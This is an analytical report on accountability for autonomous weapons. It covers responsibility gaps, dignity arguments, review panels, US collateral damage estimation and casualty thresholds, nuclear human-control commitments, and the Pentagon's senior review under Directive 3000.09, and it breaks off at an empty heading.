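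Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and requires it to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. A bereaved family might obtain money and an official explanation in this way even if no individual deserved blame. State responsibility meets part of Sparrow's demand, but it is less satisfying to someone who thinks that a particular person must have taken seriously the decision to kill.

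Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing accept responsibility in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This would be fairer than imposing blame on an unwilling officer, and might make senior people more careful about which weapons they approve. But accepting blame does not give the volunteer control over the weapon, so they could have to answer for a death that nobody could have prevented.

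Another reply is that similar gaps already exist. Oimann describes two arguments for this. Patrick Taylor Smith points out that human soldiers also act in ways their commanders did not order and could not anticipate, and Dan Saxon notes that we tolerate similar gaps with other complex weapons. If they are right, the possibility of a gap cannot by itself justify banning autonomous weapons unless it also justifies banning much of an ordinary arsenal. This would not show that more gaps are acceptable. To settle that, investigators would need to compare how often each kind of weapon causes deaths that nobody can answer for, and how many of those cases better testing or tighter limits would have prevented.

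The part of the original argument that still holds is close to the tracing condition, which requires whoever releases the weapon to know enough about it, the place and the likely errors to answer for the result. The decisive choice can therefore be the decision to launch, as with the munition over the valley, but in a crowded town it would probably have to be the approval of each attack.

### The argument from dignity

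The argument from dignity is that a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life, so letting it choose whom to kill fails to respect the person killed. This argument applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians, and it would still apply if autonomous weapons never made mistakes and a general answered for everything they did.

Sparrow defends a version of this argument in *Robots and respect* (2016), but he acknowledges that its strongest form works only if the machine itself does the killing. If a commander kills by means of the weapon, then whether using it is disrespectful depends on convention, as does which ways of treating a corpse are insulting. Sparrow thinks even this weaker foundation is enough to justify a ban. A reply in the same journal, *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), argues that autonomous weapons do not differ in the respect they show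 from widely accepted weapons such as cruise missiles, which do not understand what it means to take a life either.

The dignity argument is difficult to combine with the view that commanders answer for the weapons they release. People who hold that view usually treat the weapon as a tool. If it is only a tool, the commander did the killing, and the strongest form of the dignity argument fails.

Testing the weapons' accuracy cannot settle the disagreement. Defenders of the strong version must explain how a machine could be the killer without being responsible for the killing. Defenders of the conventional version need evidence about what people regard as degrading, especially people who live under the threat of these weapons. The conventional objection would weaken if people found the weapons less degrading as they became familiar.

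### The argument from fewer deaths

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues the opposite. As Simpson and Müller summarise his view, using robots is justified so long as fewer people would die than if humans did the fighting. Robots do not panic or take revenge. Filler is wary of the claim that machines are morally superior, but thinks refusing to use them can be wrong. A commander who chooses a familiar method over a more precise and well-constrained AI system may be accepting civilian deaths to keep a clear conscience.

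Supporters of this argument would need to compare machines with people who had the same targets, rules and information. Battlefield records alone could mislead, because commanders might give machines the easier missions. As with the malaria drug, researchers would need results from many attacks, because one would show little. They would also need to test the machines in unfamiliar settings. In Filler's example, software trained in cities learns to flag certain behaviour as hostile, but the same behaviour is ordinary among civilians in the countryside.

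Total civilian deaths also depend on the number of strikes. If a new weapon halves the deaths per strike but an army launches three times as many strikes, the total rises by 50%.

Even with good evidence that machines harm fewer civilians, someone would still need to answer for each use of force. The evidence would give a commander a strong reason to choose the machine, and the commander would then answer for that choice. It would be a more serious problem for a rule requiring a person to approve every attack, because in some settings the rule could lead to more deaths.

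### The operator who takes the blame

Requiring a person's approval can also produce someone who is responsible in name only. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest operator can take the blame, which protects the system and its designers.

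Suppose a ship's automatic gun classifies an airliner as a missile. The operator has four seconds to override it, does nothing, and the gun fires. Investigators could truthfully report that the operator had the authority and the means to prevent the attack, even though four seconds is too short to check the identification. The real fault lies with whoever left the gun in automatic mode under a civilian air route.

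Sparrow describes a less obvious version of the problem. A fighter pilot sees icons that a computer has marked as friend or foe, and shoots down an aircraft that the computer has wrongly marked as hostile. The pilot makes the final decision but depends on the computer's classification, which he cannot check.

A moral crumple zone differs from a responsibility gap in that someone does answer for the use of force, but it is the wrong person. Senior people may benefit from this misplaced blame. Filler describes a "moral car wash", in which leaders say they lacked knowledge or control and their subordinates are held accountable.

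Records can help, depending on what they contain. A log that contains only the operator's click makes the operator look guilty. If it also records what the screen displayed, how much time remained and who chose the automatic mode, investigators can examine the role of people above the operator. Even a complete log would not be enough to assign blame, since Oimann points out that establishing who caused an outcome does not establish who deserves blame for it.

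### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, the problem of many hands, in his work on public officials. When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to say who is responsible for the result. A strike on an ammunition warehouse might kill families because an analyst relied on last week's images, a weapons specialist used an average population figure, a lawyer assumed that both were current, and a commander trusted all three. Colleagues might consider each person's work normal.

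Oimann distinguishes this from a responsibility gap because the group can still answer for the outcome, even if it seems unfair to blame any one member for all of it. Better information may not solve the problem, since investigators could learn exactly what everyone did and still find that no member's fault was in proportion to the deaths. But responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves, so if a fifth officer signs a plan, the first four do not become less responsible for signing it.

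Philosophers disagree about whether a group can be a moral agent. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers more practically that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among people at different levels. That answer helps only if everyone has a clear place in the chain. A review panel may not have one, because its members can influence a strike without commanding anyone.

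### Three kinds of panel

Suppose a panel of five specialists reviews a planned strike on a warehouse. Their file contains a report that families have moved into the building. The panel overlooks the report, and the strike kills the families. Who should answer for the deaths depends partly on what power the panel had.

If the panel only advises a named commander, the commander decides and answers for the strike. Hepworth and colleagues quote Australian doctrine, which says that a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability. The advisers answer morally for their advice, so an intelligence officer who neglected to read the report is at fault and might face discipline. The officer and the commander would probably not be criminally liable if both made honest mistakes, but an adviser who hid the report so that the attack would go ahead could be. The main danger with this kind of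 panel is that the commander treats favourable advice as permission and stops thinking. Requiring the commander to write down reasons for accepting the advice would make that harder.

If the panel decides by majority vote, it is much less clear who answers for the strike. If the vote is three to two in favour, each vote for the strike is decisive, because one change of mind would have stopped it. If the vote is five to nothing, no single vote is decisive, and every member can say that the strike would have happened anyway. It would be absurd if unanimity excused them all. Each member who voted for the strike should therefore answer for supporting it on the available evidence, whether or not that vote changed the result. Members who voted against it have less to answer for, unless they knew about the families and did not tell the others.

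A vote can even approve a strike that every member opposes. A smaller panel of three might have to decide whether the warehouse is a lawful target, whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable and whether the intelligence is current. Each member answers "no" to a different question and "yes" to the other two, so all three think the strike should not go ahead. But if they vote on each question separately, every question passes by two to one and the strike is approved. If a family then asked who had judged the strike to be right, the panel could not name anyone. Philosophers call this kind of conflict between votes the discursive dilemma.

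Criminal courts try individuals, so a prosecutor would have to prove what each panel member knew and intended, which a secret ballot would make very difficult. The commander who carries out the panel's decision could also be prosecuted, since following orders is generally no excuse when an order is manifestly unlawful. A commander who is bound by the vote but whose name is on the order could easily become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a decision the panel made.

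A panel with a veto can stop a strike but cannot order one, so the commander still chooses the strike and answers for it, as with an advisory panel. If any one member can block the strike, each member is also morally answerable for overlooking a good reason to block it, and none can claim that the others outvoted them. A veto that requires a majority has the same problems as a vote. An individual veto is therefore preferable to a vote, because it makes panel members answerable without relieving the commander of responsibility.

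It is harder to hold someone legally responsible for failing to use a veto. Criminal liability for doing nothing usually requires a legal duty to act. Command responsibility would probably not apply, because courts look for effective control over the people who committed the crime, shown by powers such as giving orders and disciplining troops. The power to block one strike is much narrower. A state that wanted panel members to be legally accountable could write a duty to act into its military code.

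Members can also use a veto wrongly. If one blocks a lawful strike on the warehouse and the rockets stored there kill people in the town the next day, the enemy bears most of the blame, but the member who refused owes the town an explanation. Members should therefore put their name and a written reason on each veto. They should do the same for each decision to let a strike proceed, because otherwise a commander may take silence for approval when a member hasn't read the file.

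## Which decisions count as hardest, and how they reach higher authority

A review panel can only help with a strike that someone refers to it. Senior commanders and their advisers cannot study every target, so armed forces write rules that let junior commanders approve most strikes and refer the rest to higher authority. The strikes referred under these rules mostly have at least one of four features: grave and irreversible harm, doubt about the facts, a value judgement that measurement cannot settle, and a risk of political damage or escalation. These four features are an interpretation of the rules, not an official list.

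### Four marks of a hard case

The most obvious sign that a decision is among the hardest is that it could cause grave and irreversible harm. This criterion is too broad by itself because every killing is irreversible, so an army that applied it literally would send every lethal strike to the highest level of command. It needs a measure of scale, such as the number of civilians likely to die, or a list of places whose destruction would do lasting damage, such as dams.

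Doubt about the facts is a better guide to where strikes go wrong. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, a 2015 instruction from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, notes that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. The law also treats doubt as a reason to hold back, and Lawfare's *Armed Conflict* explains that the presumption of civilian status covers people as well as objects.

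A more senior officer may not know more about a target. In October 2001, on the first day of the US war in Afghanistan, an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house with four other people. Peter Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, told Defense Daily that his team had watched Omar for three days and believed the four were bodyguards. A lawyer at headquarters in Florida objected that nobody could prove this. The general in charge held fire, and Omar drove away. The lawyer had reason to be cautious, but referring the question to Florida produced no new evidence about the four people. A doubtful case should first go to someone who can find out more, such as an analyst with another sensor, and then to a higher authority if the commander still wants to strike.

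The third mark applies above all to proportionality, because even an accurate forecast of deaths does not settle whether they are excessive. Dorsey, drawing on conversations with senior military legal advisers, argues that this judgment is meant to be difficult because of what is at stake. A general usually knows better than a junior officer what a target is worth to the whole campaign, and can treat similar cases consistently across units, but has no special moral insight.

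Rank matters most when a strike carries political or escalation risk. A strike that harms no civilians can still bring another state into the war, and a pilot isn't placed to judge whether that risk is worth taking. For this reason, the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction refers a strike to higher authority if the weapon's effects might cross an international border, however few people live nearby.

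### Rules of engagement and target lists

Rules of engagement set out who may approve which strikes. The president or defence secretary can use them to fix casualty limits and reserve certain decisions. If neither does so, the combatant commander, who runs US operations in a region, may set limits. The 2018 edition of *JP 3-60*, the US doctrine on targeting, also let the commander of a joint force delegate target validation and the approval of target lists (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018).

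Lists, especially the no-strike list, settle some questions before a strike is considered. An earlier edition of the collateral damage instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), sorts protected places into two categories. The more sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, embassies and dams. The other includes blocks of flats, power stations, markets and any building whose function is unknown. Including buildings of unknown function is valuable because it gives planners a reason to be cautious when they don't know what a building is used for.

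Attacking a place on the no-strike list can be lawful. One member state, commenting on NATO's targeting doctrine, noted that a place may be listed for policy reasons alone (NATO, 2016). A listed place can also lose its legal protection, for example when fighters store weapons in a school. Under the 2015 instruction, normally only the combatant commander or a designated representative may then change its status, and staff must record the date and the reason.

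Forces need not wait for the change if they are taking fire from the building, or if intelligence confirms its military use and the strike is urgent. Both exceptions are reasonable, but they remove a check when people are under the most pressure.

The restricted target list contains valid military targets that forces may attack only in certain ways, for example without damaging a neighbouring pipeline. Each entry lists the reason for the restriction and who may approve an attack.

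### How a collateral damage estimate works

The 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff sets out five levels of analysis. At each of the first four, analysts mark an area around the target in which a weapon would pose an unacceptable risk. If that area contains no protected people or objects, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the estimate for that level is "high" and the analysts go on to the next.

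At level 1, the area is large enough to cover the effects of any conventional weapon in the US inventory. Analysts assume a precision-guided munition at level 2 and work with specific weapons at level 3. At level 4 they consider how nearby buildings are built, and usually require a fuse that detonates the warhead underground or inside the target, where earth or walls absorb the fragments. Each step shrinks the area but restricts the attacker more, which can increase the danger to friendly troops or the chance that the strike fails.

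A low estimate still allows some risk. In the first three levels, the limit is a 10% chance that a person standing in the open would be seriously wounded. At level 4, it is 1% structural damage to nearby buildings. People chose these limits, so the estimate contains a value judgement before a commander sees it.

Level 5 is a forecast of casualties. For each affected building, analysts calculate:

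expected casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 0.25 for people who are indoors and only in the outer part of the danger area, and 1 for everyone else. Analysts calculate casualties separately for day, night and special occasions, add the estimates for all the buildings and round up the total. A dual-use target, which serves both military and civilian purposes, always goes to level 5, and everyone in the affected part of it has a factor of 1.

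The formula produces a definite number from uncertain inputs. It assumes that the weapon works properly, and it leaves out secondary explosions and unpredictable passers-by. The supporting images may be up to 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver. When time is short, an aircrew or a forward observer may make a quick verbal estimate, which the instruction describes as a degraded method with more risk. It also warns staff never to present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count". Similarly, CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' doctrine centre, presents collateral damage estimation as an aid to decisions, not a restrictive framework.

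### Casualty thresholds and sensitive targets

Until 2018, US forces compared this estimate with a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a commander had to seek approval from someone more senior. Depending on the operation, that person could be the head of the air operations centre, the combatant commander, the defence secretary or the president.

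Thresholds for expected civilian casualties began partly as a way to keep decisions from going to higher authority. According to Gersten's account in Defense Daily, commanders wanted an agreed number after Omar's escape so that lawyers could not stop a strike whose estimate fell below it. The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the later campaign against the Islamic State, it was typically zero for low-level commanders until the rules loosened. *Obama administration eases policy on preventing civilian casualties in Iraq, Syria* (Dilanian, 2014) reported that the White House was not holding that campaign to its 2013 standard of "near-certainty" that no civilians would be harmed. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) described a further loosening.

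The legal rule on proportionality did not change in those years, so the thresholds reflected policy. Because legality also depended on the target's importance, a strike could be unlawful below the threshold or lawful above it.

Sending a case upward also does not guarantee a real review, because if the senior officer never refuses, the junior officer is still making the decision. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then the combatant commander, to ask for a limit of 15. He said Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". This is one officer's memory, and he may have asked only when his case was strong. Having to wake a general probably also discouraged weak requests.

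The Pentagon dropped the cut-off values in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues that a limit of zero was far stricter than the law requires and prolonged the war, which gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, says that lower limits led to less harm. That is plausible, although limits may also have been lower where the fighting was less intense. Woods also argues, more persuasively, that a number makes commanders who are far from the battlefield think about the civilians there.

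The sensitive-target process is the highest level of review. *JP 3-60*, as quoted in POGO's *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, defines sensitive targets as those for which planned actions "warrant President or Secretary of Defense review and approval". Combatant commanders usually set the criteria in plans and rules of engagement. Under the 2015 instruction, a target was sensitive if its casualty estimate exceeded the cut-off value, and could also be sensitive for political or environmental reasons. Orders could delegate approval of high-casualty strikes to a lower level.

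Only part of this system is public, and much of that part is old. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017) list both the sensitive-target instruction and the standing rules of engagement as secret. The Pentagon updated its targeting doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but Bloomberg News found that the 2018 version was the latest available to the public. A training syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a July 2024 edition of the collateral damage instruction, but the detailed public text dates from 2015. Outsiders therefore cannot tell exactly what replaced the casualty thresholds.

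### Three targets

This example applies the 2015 method with invented figures and thresholds. An air commander is the target engagement authority for strikes estimated to cause up to 5 civilian casualties. The combatant commander may approve up to 15, and anything higher goes to the defence secretary.

The first target is a radar in open desert. No building or road lies within the level 1 area, so the casualty estimate is low at the first step and the air commander may approve the strike. If the radar were close enough to a neutral country's border for fragments to cross it, the strike would be sensitive even though the casualty estimate would still be zero. The estimate also leaves out the risk that a nuclear-armed enemy, if it used the radar to watch for incoming missiles, might mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. Someone therefore has to know what the radar is for, and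 the rules of engagement have to reserve such targets for higher authority.

The second target is a command post under a block of flats. The building has both military and civilian uses, so it goes to level 5. It has 20,000 square feet of floor space, half of it in the danger area. With 1.2 people per 1,000 square feet by day, the estimate is 10 × 1.2 × 1 = 12. At night, when residents are home, the density rises to 4 and the estimate to 40. The combatant commander may therefore approve a daytime strike, but a night strike needs the defence secretary's approval.

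Neither number shows whether the strike would be proportionate. Twelve deaths would almost certainly be excessive if the post directed a single platoon, but proportionality would be much harder to judge if the post directed rocket fire that was killing dozens of people a day.

The third target is a power station that supplies a barracks and a hospital. Three civilians work there at night and no one lives nearby, so the estimate is 3. The air commander could approve the strike based on that number alone. But the hospital has patients on ventilators, and its generator has fuel for only twelve hours. The formula leaves these patients out because they are several kilometres from the explosion.

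In this case the lists require a higher-level decision that the estimate would not. The power station is on the no-strike list, so the combatant commander or a designated representative must first decide whether its military use makes it a valid target. The commander can then put it on the restricted list and allow an attack only on the line to the barracks.

| Target | Estimated civilian casualties | Who may approve | What decides the level |
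|---|---|---|---|
| Radar in open desert | 0 | Air commander | Low estimate at level 1 |
| The same radar beside a neutral border | 0 | Defence secretary or president | Escalation risk |
| Command post under flats, by day | 12 | Combatant commander | Casualty threshold |
| Command post under flats, at night | 40 | Defence secretary | Casualty threshold |
| Power station, at night | 3 | Combatant commander | No-strike and restricted lists |

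### Nuclear weapons

The collateral damage method does not cover nuclear weapons, but a decision to use them has all four marks and is recognisably hard without a casualty estimate. This makes nuclear use the clearest candidate for an absolute reservation, a decision that people keep for themselves whatever the circumstances.

The United States made three commitments on this in late 2024. The first was the White House framework's "in the loop" rule. As DiNapoli quotes it, the rule covered actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. It therefore applied to some of the work before that decision, such as assessing a warning of attack.

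In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was important because it came from rival nuclear powers, but it was a political statement, not a treaty, and included no means of verification.

The third commitment is section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025. According to Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, it declares a US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include validating messages from command authorities and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. The section is law, but its heading begins "Sense of Congress", according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement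 and National Defense Authorization Act*, and its declaration of what should happen is weaker than a ban.

In June 2026 President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI, which the framework accompanied. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reports the rescission but does not mention the framework, so it is unclear whether the framework's nuclear rule still applies. Section 1638 remains in force because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum.

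If the framework has lapsed, the most important loss is probably the word "informing". Section 1638 clearly protects the human steps that carry out a president's order, but it offers less protection against a president deciding in a few minutes from a picture of an incoming attack that software assembled and no one had time to check.

### When software decides which cases are hard

Outside the nuclear field, most of these devices depend on an estimate or a description of the target, and software increasingly supplies both. The main objection to relying on them is that a software error can hide a hard case from the people who are supposed to decide it. If a program forecasts 3 casualties instead of 30, the strike stays below the threshold and no senior officer hears of it. A junior officer may approve it carefully and in good faith. Dorsey warns that even when a case reaches senior officers,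 their judgment may be affected by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees.

Even without AI, a very hard case can look ordinary and go to the wrong level of authority. In March 2017, for example, a US aircraft bombed two snipers in a building in Mosul, Iraq. The blast set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. According to Defense Daily, the target engagement authority, a brigadier general, did not know that civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would not have approved the strike if he had known. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the information available before the strike conflicted on whether the risk to civilians was high.

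Software could make such errors more systematic. The Pentagon already uses a tool called the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine to automate part of the estimate. Marc Garlasco, a former targeting officer, says the military does not check predicted deaths against actual deaths, and that its planners used old census figures in Iraq in 2003. A Pentagon spokesman replied that isolating one tool's effect on civilian casualties was generally not practical. Larry Lewis, who worked on a civilian casualty study for the Joint Staff, strongly disagrees and says that predicted and actual harm differ. Lewis has the better argument, because without comparing predicted and actual deaths, no one can know whether the estimates are too low and hard cases are regularly treated as easy ones.

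One remedy is to use triggers that the software cannot set. Whatever the casualty estimate, people can send a case to higher authority if the target is on a no-strike list, has a civilian use, is near a border or appears only in old images. Such a trigger would apply to the power station. However, lists can be wrong or out of date.

Software can help with that weakness if it is only allowed to send cases up. In 2026, a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. Bloomberg News reports that some targeting experts want software to check targets against public sources such as Google Maps, and a person to review any anomalies. The program should raise an alarm if the map shows a school where the target file shows a barracks, but it should not be able to cancel an alarm because its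 own data shows no school. The drawback of this rule is false alarms, which could take up more time than reviewers have.

Random sampling is another remedy. Suppose software marks 1,000 targets a day as routine, but 10 of them are in fact hard cases. If officers check 50 at random against the original evidence, they have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 10. Over five such days the chance rises to about 92%. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover a persistent fault, provided the officers can recognise a hard case. It does much less to protect people at the targets that go unchecked, since on an average day nine or ten hard cases would still pass as routine.

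Senior officials also need to control the settings. In the example of the flats, suppose an engineer changes the assumed night-time density from 4 people per 1,000 square feet to 1. The estimate falls from 40 to 10, and the decision moves from the defence secretary to the combatant commander, although just as many people are asleep in the building. A change like that affects every later strike on a similar building, so the official who would otherwise have decided those strikes should have to approve it.

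## Panels that review a weapon before it is used

Officials who approve a new weapon affect every later strike that uses it. They cannot know where a commander will send it or who will be nearby, but they have months to find out how it recognises a target, how it fails and whether its crews understand it, which a commander can rarely do during a battle.

### The question a weapons review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to carry out a weapons review to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers usually take this to mean the weapon's normal and expected use, because almost any weapon can be used unlawfully.

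Review panels first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as with chemical weapons and lasers designed to blind. They then apply general rules against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that attackers cannot direct at a specific military target, or that do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.

No treaty bans a loitering munition that searches a valley for any rocket launcher, and its warhead injures people much as other warheads do. Whether it is lawful depends mostly on whether it can tell a launcher from a farm truck where the state expects to use it. Reviewers might conclude that it can do so in open desert but not in farming country, and approve it only for the desert.

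The duty to review a weapon applies from its first study to its adoption, so a careful state reviews the same weapon more than once. Early on, the design is easy to change, but there is little evidence about how the weapon performs. Test results come later, when contracts, a budget and officers waiting for delivery make changes harder.

### A standing panel or a legal office

Article 36 does not specify who should carry out the review or require states to publish the results. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but few have described their procedures publicly. Those that have done so differ mainly in how much of the review they leave to lawyers.

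Sweden has had a standing delegation for this purpose since 1974, three years before the Protocol. Its members have legal, military, medical and technical expertise. If they find a problem with a weapon an agency wants, they can press the agency to change the design, consider an alternative or restrict the weapon's use. Britain gives the task to military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre, who consult other specialists when they think they need to.

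The British arrangement is weak because it relies on a lawyer to know which questions to ask. Suppose a manufacturer reports that its munition recognises 98% of rocket launchers and mistakes only 2% of farm trucks for launchers. A lawyer might find that impressive, but an engineer or an officer would ask how many trucks there are. In a district with 10 launchers and 1,000 trucks, the munition would pick out about 10 launchers and 20 trucks, so about two-thirds of its targets would be trucks. A doctor would add little to this review, but a great deal to the review of a weapon with an unfamiliar effect on the body, such as a microwave device.

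A legal office works faster than a standing panel, treats similar weapons consistently, and gives advice signed by one identifiable lawyer. Its review is probably enough for a new rifle. A panel is preferable when a weapon's legality depends on how its software performs, although a legal office could provide much of the same benefit if the rules required it to attach a signed technical assessment. States publish so few reviews that outsiders cannot compare how many problems panels and legal offices catch.

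### Which American weapons need the senior review

The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but Pentagon rules require a legal review of new weapons. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) adds a senior review for certain autonomous weapons, in which top Pentagon officials must approve the weapon twice.

Some things fall outside the directive altogether, including mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles and cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that several other policies already governed cyber systems. Within the directive's scope, four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

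- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that protect bases, ships or vehicles with people in them from sudden or massed attacks, by engaging equipment ("materiel targets")
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again by engaging equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it

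The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is new. The 2012 version, which the Department of Defense replaced in 2023, exempted defensive weapons only at manned installations and on manned platforms, and did not let them select humans as targets. The original exemption was easy to justify because a crew might die if its gun could not fire without permission, but that argument is much weaker for an empty boat. Limiting the exemption to weapons that target equipment does not guarantee that nobody gets hurt, because an approaching speedboat is equipment and may have people aboard.

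An exemption covers a weapon only for a particular use, so a regional commander who wants to use a ship's exempt gun against fighters on shore needs specific approval. A service that considers its weapon exempt should also document why, before development and again before fielding.

The munition over the valley fits none of the four exemptions because it selects its own targets, attacks instead of defending, and kills. The service that wants it must therefore get both approvals.

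### Two approvals

The first approval comes before formal development, which begins after engineers have completed a preliminary design. Research and early prototypes can go ahead without it. The second comes before fielding, which the directive defines as putting the weapon into operational use, regardless of how the service buys it. A weapon labeled a prototype therefore still needs review before it is used in battle.

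| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow for it |
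| Failures | The design minimises them | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests cover realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do |
| Correction | No separate requirement | Engineers have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | The planned use follows them |
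| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | The full legal review is complete |

The service would first have to show that the munition's design meets the directive's limits on the time and area of each attack. It would also have to explain how the design and the plans for using it account for risks to farm trucks and anything else that is not a target. At the second approval, the officials would look at what happened when testers put decoys in the valley, and whether ordinary operators understood what the munition was doing.

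The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The officials must therefore decide what rate is acceptable, such as one wrong attack in a hundred or one in ten thousand. All three must approve, so each has a veto.

An Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports the senior reviewers. Its members come from ten offices covering policy, acquisition, research, law, AI, testing, strategy, communications and military resources. This makes it a cross-domain panel in the sense that it spans several professions, though it has no seat for a doctor, and every member must be a federal employee or on active duty. The group also advises services on whether a weapon needs the senior review, but only when they ask.

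In cases of "urgent military need", any of the approving officials may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the process. A waiver removes the approvals and the list of things the officials must verify. The services must still fulfil their separate duties to test the weapon and carry out a legal review.

### What is known about its use

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive first took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The publication suggested that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or any that did had received a waiver.

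The first explanation is plausible. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who signed the 2023 directive, cites Aegis destroyers and Phalanx guns as autonomous weapons that the department has used for decades. These defend ships under human supervision, so they would normally be exempt from review. The department could therefore have a fair number of autonomous weapons in service and still have no reviews on record.

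The Pentagon seems to have begun senior reviews of autonomous weapons by August 2023, when one of its senior experts on autonomy told DefenseScoop that "we have started that process" but suggested that the details were classified. A spokesperson then declined to say whether any weapon had gone through the review. The Pentagon has published no count of approvals, refusals or waivers, so the public cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

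Congress may know more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the department must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and must report to them every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 also requires it to notify Congress of waivers. The service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that, as of April 2026, the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model in an autonomous weapon.

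### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. By early December the January 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version, so any changes are unknown. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the revision quietly, as NDTV reports it did with its targeting doctrine.

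The memorandum requires the update to ensure "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The update must also fit a broader policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and keeping AI reliable and controllable. The memorandum mentions neither the senior review nor the directive's standard of appropriate human judgement. The new text could keep the review to preserve control or shorten it to speed up deployment.

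"Controllability" is defined as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This is a concern because a weapon could meet that definition if someone watched it and could recall it, even if nobody had judged beforehand whether it should be in the area at all.

The memorandum also requires an annual review of the directive. Pentagon directives are normally reviewed every ten years, according to one of the officials behind the 2023 update, writing in War on the Rocks. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original directive, describes that update as the first major one since 2012. Annual reviews would help keep the rules current with the technology. But a weapon that takes five years to develop could be subject to five versions of the rules, and each new set of officials could have an easy opportunity to loosen them. Arms Control Association reports that the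 Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the existing review process into law, which would make it harder to remove. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon.

Another clause of NSPM-11 rescinds Biden's 2024 memorandum and its "associated guidance", which probably includes the White House framework's rule on nuclear weapons, although the clause does not name the rule.

A separate Pentagon memorandum, on weapons that shoot down or disable drones, shows more clearly what faster review can involve. The department's announcement, which the St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says that legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the necessary information. Approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk. If they refuse a request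 to use such a weapon, they must document their reasons and send them to a joint task force. The announcement mentions no similar duty for approvals. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the defence secretary reissued the memorandum in November.

Ten days is reasonable when another service has already reviewed the same weapon for the same use, and the memorandum sensibly tells services to share completed reviews. But ten days is very little time for a lawyer to understand new software. The legal review matters more because many of these weapons operate under human supervision to defend bases against equipment, which exempts them from the senior review. Requiring written reasons only for refusals also makes approval the easier choice for a busy official. Requiring reasons for either decision would correct this, though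 it would add some paperwork.

### Panels that advise but do not approve

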